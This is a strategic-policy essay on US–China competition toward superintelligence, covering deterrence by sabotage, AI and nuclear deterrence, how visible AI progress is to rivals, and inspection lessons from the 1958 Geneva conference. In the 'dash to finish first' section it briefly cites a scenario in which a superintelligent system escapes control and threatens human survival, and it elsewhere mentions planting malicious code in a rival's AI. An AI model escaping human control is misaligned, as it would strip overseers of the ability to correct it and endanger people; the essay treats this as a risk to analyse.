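Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates objections that he first made with two RAND colleagues. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of targets that make up the other's AI industry without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that neither could trust its intelligence on the other enough to start a war, because superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, none of which obviously marks the moment to attack. He adds that if one side reached superintelligence before being attacked, it could then prevent the attack.

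Mazarr also rejects the analogy with the Cold War. Nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike, whereas MAIM requires each side to stay ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence. He and his colleagues feared the result would be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews the arguments on both sides, including Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's reply to the critics, and adds some of its own. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) One answer is that a threat can deter without a clear threshold. Nobody knows what a Russian drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew there would be no response. Another is that a state can show its limits by starting with small cyberattacks, which leaves time to negotiate before anything worse. Powerful AI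 chips are also concentrated in relatively few places. And China might not need to destroy American systems if it could make the United States afraid to use them for military purposes, either by planting malicious code in them or by merely claiming that it had.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different attacks in mind. Mazarr's objection about hundreds of targets is strong against a missile campaign but weaker against hacking, which *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests could make missiles unnecessary. But the attacks a government would be most willing to carry out also do the damage that a determined rival could most easily repair. To stop such a rival for years, A would probably have to escalate to attacks that carry a real risk of war.

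Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates probabilities for the theory, with the United States in the lead and China as the possible attacker. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 per cent chance that all three will happen.

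The same figures, which are one researcher's guesses, imply a 42 per cent chance that China attacks to that effect, and a 17 per cent chance that it does so and the United States refuses to yield. If they are right, the United States would defy China's attempt at deterrence by sabotage about two times in five.

There are also reasons to expect no attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not go ahead, although China had no bomb until 1964 and could not have retaliated in kind. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine that either country would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless research, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving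 itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and might do so again to avoid falling under another state's power. Mueller adds that China may be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. In that case it would rather spy on American laboratories than wreck them.

Mazarr would replace MAIM with restraint and resilience. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while watching each other closely and making their own systems harder to cripple. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over either winning the race or slowing it. Dispersing and hardening B's data centres makes an attack on them less likely to succeed, but doesn't reduce A's fear of what they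 will produce. Resilience in A does, because A would have less to lose from B's breakthrough if its hospitals, banks and armed forces could keep working under an AI-enabled cyberattack. In the example, A's share after the breakthrough would be higher than 10.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

A state's best protection against a much stronger rival is a nuclear arsenal that would survive the rival's attack. How bad the future looks to a state that is behind in AI depends largely on whether AI could remove this protection.

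*Superintelligence Strategy* lists several ways AI might undermine a country's nuclear deterrent. AI could make the oceans "transparent", so that submarines could no longer hide. It could track mobile missile launchers on land, or design a missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. The paper calls the result a strategic monopoly and distinguishes it from a lesser advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly ruin a country's infrastructure but leave its nuclear forces intact. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it broke nuclear deterrence and the leap in capability came too quickly for rivals to match or interrupt.

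Fearon, who gave the 1995 account of the commitment problem, doubts that this will happen. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that a disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. This would take thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. If a plan had only 200 steps, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them worked would be about 13 per cent. Better AI might improve the odds of each step, but a government would still have no good way of knowing those odds.

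The defender can also make the attacker's task harder by using decoys, choosing its movements at random, and cutting its nuclear command systems off from outside networks. If the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. A near-perfect missile defence would encourage rivals to deliver bombs by other routes, such as smuggling them into the country in advance. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of generals, but thinks nuclear weapons would be a minor worry by then.

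Delaney concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and a vastly larger economy, but it has not been able to remove the Kim family or stop North Korea's weapons programme. In a confrontation between nuclear states, the side that cares more about the outcome can raise the risk of nuclear war until the other gives way, even if its army is weaker. He adds that a country able to defeat any opponent might still not want to. For the United States, fighting China would use up resources, and any Chinese missiles that survived could destroy an American city.

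Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable. They compare people speculating about how superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but it does not show how likely such a defeat is. Greater intelligence also would not remove some of the obstacles Fearon describes. Even a superintelligence could not foresee the result of a coin toss that a general has yet to make. Fearon's argument is weaker on timing, because the countermeasures protect a state only if it puts them in place before its rival's new capability is ready. He accepts that states may have to hurry to restore their deterrents, and that the resulting arms race would itself be dangerous.

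Accepting Fearon's argument could reassure A's leaders more than visiting B's laboratories would. Suppose a secure nuclear arsenal would preserve a share worth 30 to A after B's breakthrough. War would bring A only 25, so A would not go to war even if it knew B was certain to succeed. Inspection can correct A's estimate of p, but A also needs to know what B could do to it after a breakthrough.

### Acting on a false belief

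Mueller expects deterrence to depend more on what leaders believe about AGI's approach and consequences than on how close it really is. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that a state that believed a rival was about to neutralize its deterrent might feel compelled to strike first. Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely, because leaders would rarely see enough to gain from the gamble. He is more worried about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other may be tempted to strike, the situation Schelling described.

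AI could make such a crisis harder to manage. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival's hackers had already compromised its forces. Both sides might then expect to win. In a dispute over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, each side could worry about losing both the war and the means to build AI.

Fearon gives one example of a state that responded to a feared capability before it existed. Concern about American missile defence appears to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could get around it, even though the defence was nowhere near able to stop a Russian attack. Russia did not attack the United States. Building new weapons may be a more typical response to this kind of fear than preventive war, but one case is not enough to show this.

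So far, neither government seems to expect a sudden defeat. Mazarr reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. According to Delaney, influential people in China are also more likely than influential Americans to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. These views have a calming effect for now, but if the Chinese skeptics were wrong and suddenly changed their minds, China's estimate of p might jump past the threshold with little time left for diplomacy.

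### The dash to finish first

A state that cannot stop a rival's project may try to outrun it instead. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which the United States is close to superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance that its system will escape control and threaten human survival. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it considers just as bad because the result would be either loss of control or Chinese dominance. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* contrasts such odds with the three-in-a-million risk that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set as his limit before the first atomic test, when some scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

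Of the three kinds of attack, the dash is the most like Schelling's problem, since each state may rush only because it expects the other to. *The Manhattan Trap* calls this a trust dilemma. In its illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let q be the chance that the rival races. The expected payoff is then 10(1 − q) for holding back and 2 − q for racing, so a state should hold back unless it is more than about 89 per cent sure that its rival will race.

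That limit is very forgiving because the winner gains so little. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the limit would fall to 50 per cent. If it were worth more than 10, each side would do best to race whatever the other did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Governments that expect victory in the AI race to bring safety and wealth will not see a trust dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* therefore depends heavily on its claim that winning is itself dangerous, because the winner might lose control of its system or a few people might use it to overthrow democracy at home.

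A dash for superintelligence also makes the other kinds of attack more likely. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a state could race towards superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence could do, if the state could hide how close it was, or if its rivals still thought they might win. The paper cites a war game of such a race in which the states that fell behind regularly turned to military force. Players risk nothing in a game, so this is weak evidence about real governments, but it shows that people in that position readily think of using force.

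Better security may help the leader keep its lead, but it would also give rivals more reason to stop the project by force, since they could no longer keep up by stealing its research and model weights. Delaney suggests that people who want MAIM to work should not want AI laboratories to adopt the strongest possible cybersecurity, because it would hide their progress from foreign governments and protect them from all but the more violent forms of sabotage.

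## How suddenly AI advances and what a rival can see

A state has little reason to fear a sudden AI breakthrough if progress comes in regular steps that it can watch. Epoch AI, a research organization, tracks this progress by combining each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Globaia notes that the scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, in nearly a straight line. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts OpenAI's September 2026 model at 166. Epoch's trend line, drawn through models released up to June, gave 165 for the same week.

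Leads have also been short. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI finds that the next longest lead lasted just over three months. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led another measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, just ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60.

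Even open-weight models are not far behind. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157 on Epoch's index in July 2026. OpenAI had passed that level in early March, so Kimi K3 trailed by a little over four months. The lag was about seven months for GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, and only five weeks for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, which is about two months of progress.

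This lag is measured only between released models, and its length may depend on their release. Developers can train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. According to a safety document quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI has strengthened its protections against unauthorized distillation. A company that kept its best model to itself might leave its rivals much further behind.

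### Where progress has jumped

The index contains one clear step. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which spend extra compute working through a problem before they answer. Epoch fits separate lines to reasoning models and older kinds of model. The line for reasoning models starts almost five points above the older one, a gain that would have taken about nine months at the old rate of six points a year. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes an immediate jump in performance on many difficult problems.

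The date of the change is less certain than this suggests. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the break in the index to April 2024, before any reasoning model was released. It also finds a smaller break in October in METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

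Scores on single tests move much more abruptly than the index. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score at its launch in March 2026 was 0.5 per cent, from Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September. The September score is fairly comparable with the earlier ones because it comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 per cent, achieved on a harness with features OpenAI designed.

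A jump like this is compatible with steady underlying progress. Suppose a model at 165 on Epoch's index solves half the puzzles, and each extra point multiplies the odds of success by 1.7. A model at 155, where Epoch puts Opus 4.6, would then succeed 0.5 per cent of the time, and a model at 166 would succeed 63 per cent. These assumptions are chosen to match the first and last scores and fit less well in between, since they imply about 14 per cent for Opus 5. But they show how a model that almost always fails can be only 11 points, or less than ten months of ordinary progress, behind one that usually succeeds.

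Military abilities may improve suddenly, as scores on a single test can, rather than steadily, like an average of many tests. A system that almost always fails to break into an air-defence network is of little use, but one that usually succeeds could decide a war. A rival could watch an index of average performance rise at its normal rate and still be surprised when a particular attack began to work.

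Other abilities have also improved abruptly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 27.6 per cent on RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, and that its successor scored 64.9 per cent. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures tasks that models do without writing out their reasoning by how long each would take a person. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that models would manage 30-minute tasks by the end of the decade. Their rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra is already 15 to 40 minutes, though most of their tasks had become too easy to give a firm figure.

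The jump that matters most to a worried rival took place inside Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and the figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI has since announced, in a statement Zvi quotes, that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released that meets the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety rules.

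Evidence from ordinary work is less dramatic. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard for an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on OpenAI's internal use of AI. From June to October 2026, the length of task that the models completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's measurements implied. If AI were already improving itself rapidly, its work inside OpenAI should have been improving rapidly too. So far, the jumps look like sudden gains on particular tasks rather than the start of an intelligence explosion.

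### What laboratories have not released

Most of these figures describe released models, which may be less capable than the models their developers have not released. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. In September, the company had made a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, based on the same model's work. So for at least a month, OpenAI had a system whose abilities outsiders could judge only from the results the company chose to publish.

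Companies also withhold models because they are dangerous. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, after the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which does not appear in Epoch's trend. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's own figures, says this model lay above the earlier trend. The pace of improvement had risen to between 1.9 and 4.3 times its earlier rate, depending on where the new trend starts. But few tests were hard enough to measure the model well, and the error bars are large.

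Even a released model can do more for its owner than for a foreign tester. Pruet and colleagues point out that many tasks are impossible for a model at low reasoning effort but possible with enough compute. A rival that tests the model on an ordinary budget may therefore underestimate what its owner can do with a whole data centre.

### What an outsider can see without permission

Sites large enough to train frontier models are hard to hide, and their substations and cooling equipment give an observer a rough idea of how many chips are inside. States have come to tolerate satellites, which can photograph all of this. Since large sites take many months to build, an observer learns early how much compute a rival will have, but learns little about what the rival will do with it.

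Chip purchases leave records with manufacturers and customs offices, and smuggling can leave traces too. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Job advertisements and published papers help an observer guess what a laboratory is working on. If the laboratory stops publishing, the observer has to decide whether its researchers have found something valuable or abandoned the subject.

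A rival can learn more from a released model, because it can test the model directly. A restricted model may still have visible effects. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported a spike in disclosures of software flaws after Claude Mythos appeared, and took this as a sign that AI was finding such flaws on a large scale. Disclosures would not have spiked if a government had kept the flaws secret for its own hackers to use.

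Some of the most important advances leave hardly any trace, because a new algorithm may be only a few pages of code. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better software cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about six every year. At that rate, a training run that needs 60,000 chips this year would need 10,000 next year and fewer than 2,000 the year after. A rival looking for large data centers could miss a run that small.

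A new training method can be equally hard to see. Photographs of data centres taken in the summer of 2024 would not have shown that OpenAI was about to release reasoning models. Automated research could also begin inside existing data centres. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States already has more than five million specialized AI chips. If a company moved a tenth of its chips from serving customers to running automated researchers, its buildings would look the same and use about as much power. Customers might notice slower service, but they could not tell why. Outsiders know Anthropic's 26 per cent figure only because the company published it.

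### The observability problem

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) objects to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction because a state cannot sabotage a dangerous project it fails to recognize. The article argues that chips, compute and data centres are poor guides to progress if the decisive advance is a new algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data. A breakthrough could also come too quickly for intelligence agencies to interpret it. And at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites.

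A state could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. It might see the rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and sabotage a harmless project, or it might overlook a new model architecture and do nothing. More spying could make these mistakes more likely, because a spy who can see a laboratory's progress can often steal its methods. That gives the laboratory good reason to tighten its secrecy, and its government may spread false information to make the work look less advanced than it is.

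The article's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. R1 scored 140 on Epoch's index, three points below OpenAI's o1, which had come out five weeks earlier, so it did not advance the frontier. The surprise was that a Chinese company was so close behind and had spent so little. This is good evidence that governments can misjudge a rival's position, but weaker evidence that a rival could suddenly pull far ahead unnoticed.

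Delaney gives the best reply. He thinks China will watch American AI closely and that American laboratories are probably not secure enough to prevent it. He also expects automated research to speed up over months or years, which would give China time to notice the early stages. A much faster speed-up might catch China off guard, while the United States might never gain a decisive lead if the speed-up were much slower. He admits that a large algorithmic advance could still surprise China, but thinks this is unlikely because progress has been fairly steady.

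That steadiness is weaker evidence than it seems, because the public record consists mainly of released models. Spies could fill some of the gap, but Delaney grants that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than tracking its development. His reply is also stronger for China than for the United States. AI Frontiers judges that Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones, although the open-weight models they publish partly offset this.

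### How much warning there might be

Suppose that a laboratory would become dangerous to its rivals if it improved its best system by 28 points on Epoch's index, about as much as the frontier rose in the two years to September 2026. Suppose also that outsiders see each new system three months after the laboratory has it. A rival that relies on released models would then notice the first improvements after three months, and its warning would last as long as the laboratory took to make the rest of the 28-point gain. These numbers are illustrative.

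| Course of progress | Points a year | Time to gain 28 points | Warning from released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 14 | 24 months | 21 months |
| Middling | 56 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Fast | 336 | 1 month | None |

The slow course continues the present trend and fits the public record best. A rival would see several generations of models, and probably new data centres, before the danger point. If the rival stayed four months behind, it would be only about five points below the leader throughout.

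In the middle scenario, automated research makes the leader's progress four times as fast, which is near the top of the range in the notes on Mythos Preview. Three months might be enough to prepare a cyberattack but would be very little time to negotiate an agreement. A rival that began five points behind and kept improving at 14 points a year would be 26 points behind by the end, so the leader's advantage would have grown from four months to almost two years.

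In the fast course, the leader would reach the danger point before outsiders saw the first improved model. A well-placed spy might provide a few weeks' notice, if the rival's government believed the report. Otherwise, the rival would have only indirect signs, such as a rising share of automated research. These signs could make a fast course seem more likely but would not show when it would begin.

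## The 1958 Geneva conference and what inspection must prove

A government that cannot judge a rival's progress from outside may want to send inspectors. In 1958 the two Cold War alliances spent more than five weeks in Geneva discussing how to guard against surprise attack, and they agreed on nothing. The conference opened on 10 November, with the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Italy on one side and the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Albania on the other. William Foster, a former deputy secretary of defense, led the American delegation, and Vasily Kuznetsov, a first deputy foreign minister, led the Soviet one.

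### What the American experts had already concluded

In *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Killian* that summer, Secretary of State Dulles asked Killian, President Dwight Eisenhower's science adviser, how much the inspection schemes then under discussion would protect the country. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Eisenhower about surprise attack on 2 July. Twelve days later, as Kistiakowsky recalls in *Letter From Kistiakowsky to Killian*, Eisenhower asked for a careful study by a small group to prepare for possible negotiations.

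The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) finished its secret report on 15 August. The chemist George Kistiakowsky chaired the group, whose six other members included General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force. A panel of scientists had advised the group that agreements merely to observe and report would give "very inadequate protection" against a massive nuclear attack, especially one by missiles. A little observation would have some value, but even unlimited inspection would not be decisive.

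The group therefore proposed that agreements aim to make an attack unrewarding rather than to lengthen the warning of it, which would require limits on the size, readiness or location of forces. The United States would also have to make its retaliatory forces less vulnerable, with or without an agreement. The group noted that Soviet proposals had stressed arms limits more than inspection, and it doubted that the talks could deal with the threat unless they covered both. It suggested telling the Soviets in advance what the Americans were willing to discuss, as the United States had done before the separate experts' talks on detecting nuclear tests.

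The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep limits on forces out of the talks, according to a summary in *Arms Control and Disarmament*, a volume of the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*. *Memorandum From Minshull to Killian* (Minshull, 1958) set out the choice for a September meeting with the secretaries of state and defense. The delegation could discuss inspection alone or also consider such limits. The chiefs prevailed, and Foster's delegation went to Geneva to discuss only inspection, although the government's own experts had concluded that inspection alone would achieve little.

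### Five weeks without an agenda

On the day the conference opened, the Soviet government sent Washington a note calling it useless to consider surprise attack without certain steps towards disarmament (TASS, *USSR Note on Surprise Attack Conference*, 1958). Kuznetsov then told the delegates that reliable protection would require a complete ban on nuclear weapons, an end to bases on foreign soil and cuts in conventional forces. Foster did not mention disarmament. He called the meeting a conference of technical experts and insisted that its aim was "reducing" the danger of surprise attack, while the Soviet side spoke of "preventing" it. The difference in wording mattered because the August report had concluded that only extensive disarmament, including the abolition of nuclear weapons, could prevent a massive attack, and that other measures might at best reduce the danger.

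The Soviet proposals did include inspection by observers at railway junctions, large ports and important highways, provided that both sides also took steps to disarm. Aircraft would photograph Europe up to 800 kilometres on either side of the line between the alliances, as well as part of the Soviet Far East and a corresponding part of the United States. Aerial photography of the whole of both countries, which Eisenhower had proposed in 1955, would wait until the last stage of disarmament, when the governments trusted each other.

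The European belt would have covered East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland but only the western edge of the Soviet Union, so it would have been more useful against massed armies in Germany than against bombers and missiles based far to the east. Earlier Soviet proposals had also included the Rapacki Plan, which would have limited forces and banned nuclear weapons in a central European zone containing both German states.

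The Western experts concentrated on techniques for watching weapons. CIA's *Participation in Geneva Surprise Attack Discussions* (1959) reproduces a memo in which the American missile group described its work to Jerome Wiesner, an engineer on the delegation. The group had tried to design a system that could find launch sites from the air and pass on a warning in time. Its members disagreed throughout about whether communications could be fast enough. They recommended testing aerial searches on real missile sites, because nobody knew how reliable the searches would be. They also knew too little about whether Soviet missiles would be fixed or mobile. If communications proved inadequate, they wrote, limits and some disarmament might be the only answer, but their instructions ruled out discussing either.

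The Americans also did not confide fully in their allies. The five Western countries' missile experts first met on 25 November, two weeks into the conference. The Americans took many technical details from the magazine *Aviation Week* to avoid revealing what they knew about American and Soviet missiles. The missile group never held a working session with the Soviet side. According to the memo, the group would probably have needed logarithm tables and graph paper for such a session.

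The conference adjourned on 18 December without a date for resuming. N.Z. Press Association's *Conference at Geneva* reported that the two sides had disagreed about the agenda from the start. Kuznetsov told journalists that the West had turned the conference "into a means of preparing a surprise attack", because Western control posts on Soviet soil would gather military information. The accusation was exaggerated, but it had some basis. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack had noted that an exchange about the means of attack might have intelligence value for the United States, and its report included a CIA appendix on what inspection agreements would reveal. The Americans could have sincerely wanted both safety and information, but a Soviet general had no way to tell which mattered more to them.

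In a 1997 article in *Diplomatic History*, the historian Jeremi Suri describes the conference as part of an American search for a technological solution to the arms race. This fits Foster's instructions, but several of the government's experts had already concluded that the solution would not work. Moscow's intentions are harder to judge, because TASS was writing for the public. Kuznetsov's opening demands went far beyond anything Washington would accept, and he may have chosen them for that reason. A more modest exchange of inspection for limits might have been possible, but the American delegation could not find out because it could not discuss limits.

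Participants including Wohlstetter and Wiesner came to see the vulnerability of retaliatory forces as the real problem. The August report shows that this idea was familiar in Washington before the conference, which probably did more to strengthen it than to create it. *Letter From Killian to Herter* reports the scientists' view that talks on arms limits needed much better technical preparation. The armed forces were slower to change their position. When the State Department proposed a new study, Twining replied for the Joint Chiefs in *Memorandum From Twining to McElroy* that the study should stay within existing policy, which did not include limits on readiness or deployment.

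### Finding the guilty and clearing the innocent

After the conference, Schelling proposed judging an inspection system by how well it finds the truth when someone is trying to hide it, and by how well it lets a government reveal the truth convincingly when that is in its own interest. A system can be good at one and poor at the other. He compared the first to a scheme for discovering the guilty and the second to a scheme that lets the innocent establish their innocence.

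A government planning a surprise attack has a strong incentive to hide its preparations, so inspectors must be good at finding them. The inspectors' confidence that no attack is being prepared comes mostly from searching for months and finding nothing suspicious, but they might also find nothing if a force were well hidden.

A war that starts by mistake is different because both sides want the truth to come out. Schelling asks how the United States could prove it was not attacking if the Soviet Union feared it was. A message might be enough in a few cases, for instance if a Soviet bomb exploded by accident on a Soviet base and Moscow quickly said so. Usually the accused side would have to show where its forces were and that they could not take advantage of a rival who believed it and held back.

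He took an example from the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in which meteors appear on Soviet radar and Soviet bombers set off towards the United States. American bombers take off in response, and each fleet detects the other over the Arctic and concludes that the attack is real. To stop the war, the two governments would have to turn their bombers back without giving either side a dangerous advantage, and each would have to see the other doing it. They might have only hours. Radar that cannot reliably detect a bomber trying to slip past could still confirm the withdrawal, because a pilot who wants to be seen can fly within its view. This is positive evidence, because it shows what the bomber is doing.

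By these standards, the Geneva delegations argued about the harder task, guarding against a planned attack, and neglected the prevention of accidental war, which both had reason to care about. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack had found that observation was weak against a planned missile attack but more useful for avoiding accidental war. If a nuclear weapon exploded and nobody knew whose it was, a government with inspectors in the other country would be less likely to order an immediate counterattack. On the opening day of the conference, Moscow radio complained that American bombers were carrying nuclear weapons towards the Soviet frontier, and that an irresponsible pilot or a technical fault could cause a disaster. Both governments might have been interested in a narrow agreement on how to prove that such an incident was not an attack, though Moscow's insistence on disarmament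 could have blocked that too.

### Why inspection needed limits

Schelling thought that inspection without limits had become much harder since 1955. With hydrogen bombs, an attacker needed fewer aircraft, so there would be less to notice before a raid. Missiles shortened the time between the first preparations and the explosions. He called it obsolete to study photographs for signs of massing forces. Inspectors would have to watch strategic forces continuously and send trustworthy reports within a few hours, and eventually within minutes, without raising too many false alarms.

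A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents. If its crew's preparations were visible for 15 minutes before launch, an observer would have at most 45 minutes to get a message to a distant capital and convince the people there. The host government could also forge an all-clear or cut the line, so an accidental break in the line would look much like the start of a war.

Even a timely warning is useful only if the government can do something sensible with it. The government could strike first, but then a false alarm would start a war. It could put its own forces on alert and make sure the rival noticed, but the alert could not last, because bombers run out of fuel and crews need sleep. The rival might wait until the planes had to land. Schelling suggested using the days of high alert to negotiate emergency limits on forces, and warned that a government would need to work out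 well beforehand what to demand and how to check compliance.

His main remedy was to make inspection easier. If observers cannot follow every aircraft, missile and submarine, the two sides can agree to keep them where observers can watch them. Limits on deployment can also make an attack less effective. If each side kept its missiles far from the other's, they would be less accurate and so much less effective against missiles in concrete shelters, though almost as effective against cities.

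Limiting the number of missiles can also help, although a lower limit is not always safer. In one of Schelling's examples, each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the victim's missiles, and 100 survivors are enough to deter an attack. The attacker has to fire all its missiles at once, without seeing which ones hit. The last column below subtracts the legal limit from the number of missiles the attacker needs.

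| Limit for each side | Missiles needed to leave fewer than 100 | Missiles a cheat must hide |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Just over 200 | A handful |
| 400 | Just over 800 | Just over 400 |
| 800 | Just over 2,400 | Just over 1,600 |

Inspectors who might overlook 50 missiles would be almost useless under a limit of 200 but quite adequate under a limit of 800. Schelling thought this example too simple to be a strong argument for arms races, but it shows that how good inspection must be depends on what the agreement allows.

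The scientists advising the Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack rejected rules that would make missiles slower to launch, because such rules would be extremely complex to monitor and would favour a side that cheated, whose missiles would be ready while the other side's were not. They preferred limits on the number of missiles, but only with unrestricted inspection from the ground and the air, and the Soviet Union offered nothing like that access in 1958.

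### A laboratory accused of hiding a breakthrough

In the case of the rumour, suppose A puts the chance that B has a self-improving system at 20 per cent, and that inspectors would find such a system 60 per cent of the time if it existed. If they find nothing, A's estimate should fall to about 9 per cent. That may be enough to prevent an attack, because in the earlier example of reliable sabotage with little downside for A, A attacked only if it put the chance of a breakthrough above 12.5 per cent. But if A had started at 50 per cent, the same inspection finding nothing would leave its estimate at about 29 per cent. A would need inspectors who could find a hidden system about 86 per cent of the time to get below 12.5 per cent.

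Inspectors may have more time to check a laboratory than a missile, since a rumour about research might leave A weeks to decide. But a self-improving system would be much harder to recognize than a missile, because it could run on the same computers as an ordinary coding assistant.

An innocent laboratory would also find it harder to clear itself than a bomber pilot would. A bomber seen on radar cannot be somewhere else, but if B shows A's experts a harmless model, the dangerous one may be a file on another machine. B would do better to account for its chips, since a system cannot run without them. But if B has 100,000 advanced chips and can show how it has used 95,000 of them, A still has to ask whether the remaining 5,000 could run the system it fears. At present nobody knows how many chips a self-improving system would need, so B could be entirely honest and still fail to convince A.

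Schelling's point about deployment suggests a partial remedy. The two states could agree to do large-scale automated research only at declared sites. An undeclared site full of AI chips would then be a warning sign, even if inspectors could not tell what its software was doing. The agreement could still become obsolete if researchers found a way to do the same work on far fewer chips. In 1958 the Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack listed unforeseen technological breakthroughs among the dangers of signing an agreement.

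A and B would also have to arrange access before the rumour began. Schelling recommended building more inspection capacity than an agreement required. Inspectors monitoring a ban on nuclear tests, for example, would then have the transport, equipment and communications to help in an unrelated crisis. For AI, technical staff who already handled routine reports of incidents at the laboratory might also be able to help in a crisis. Engineers who had to negotiate visas and passwords after the accusation might arrive too late, or find that B had already moved the evidence.

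### The 2024 talks on AI

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and again the delegations did not match. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. The meeting focused on military uses of AI but drifted towards politics and trade.

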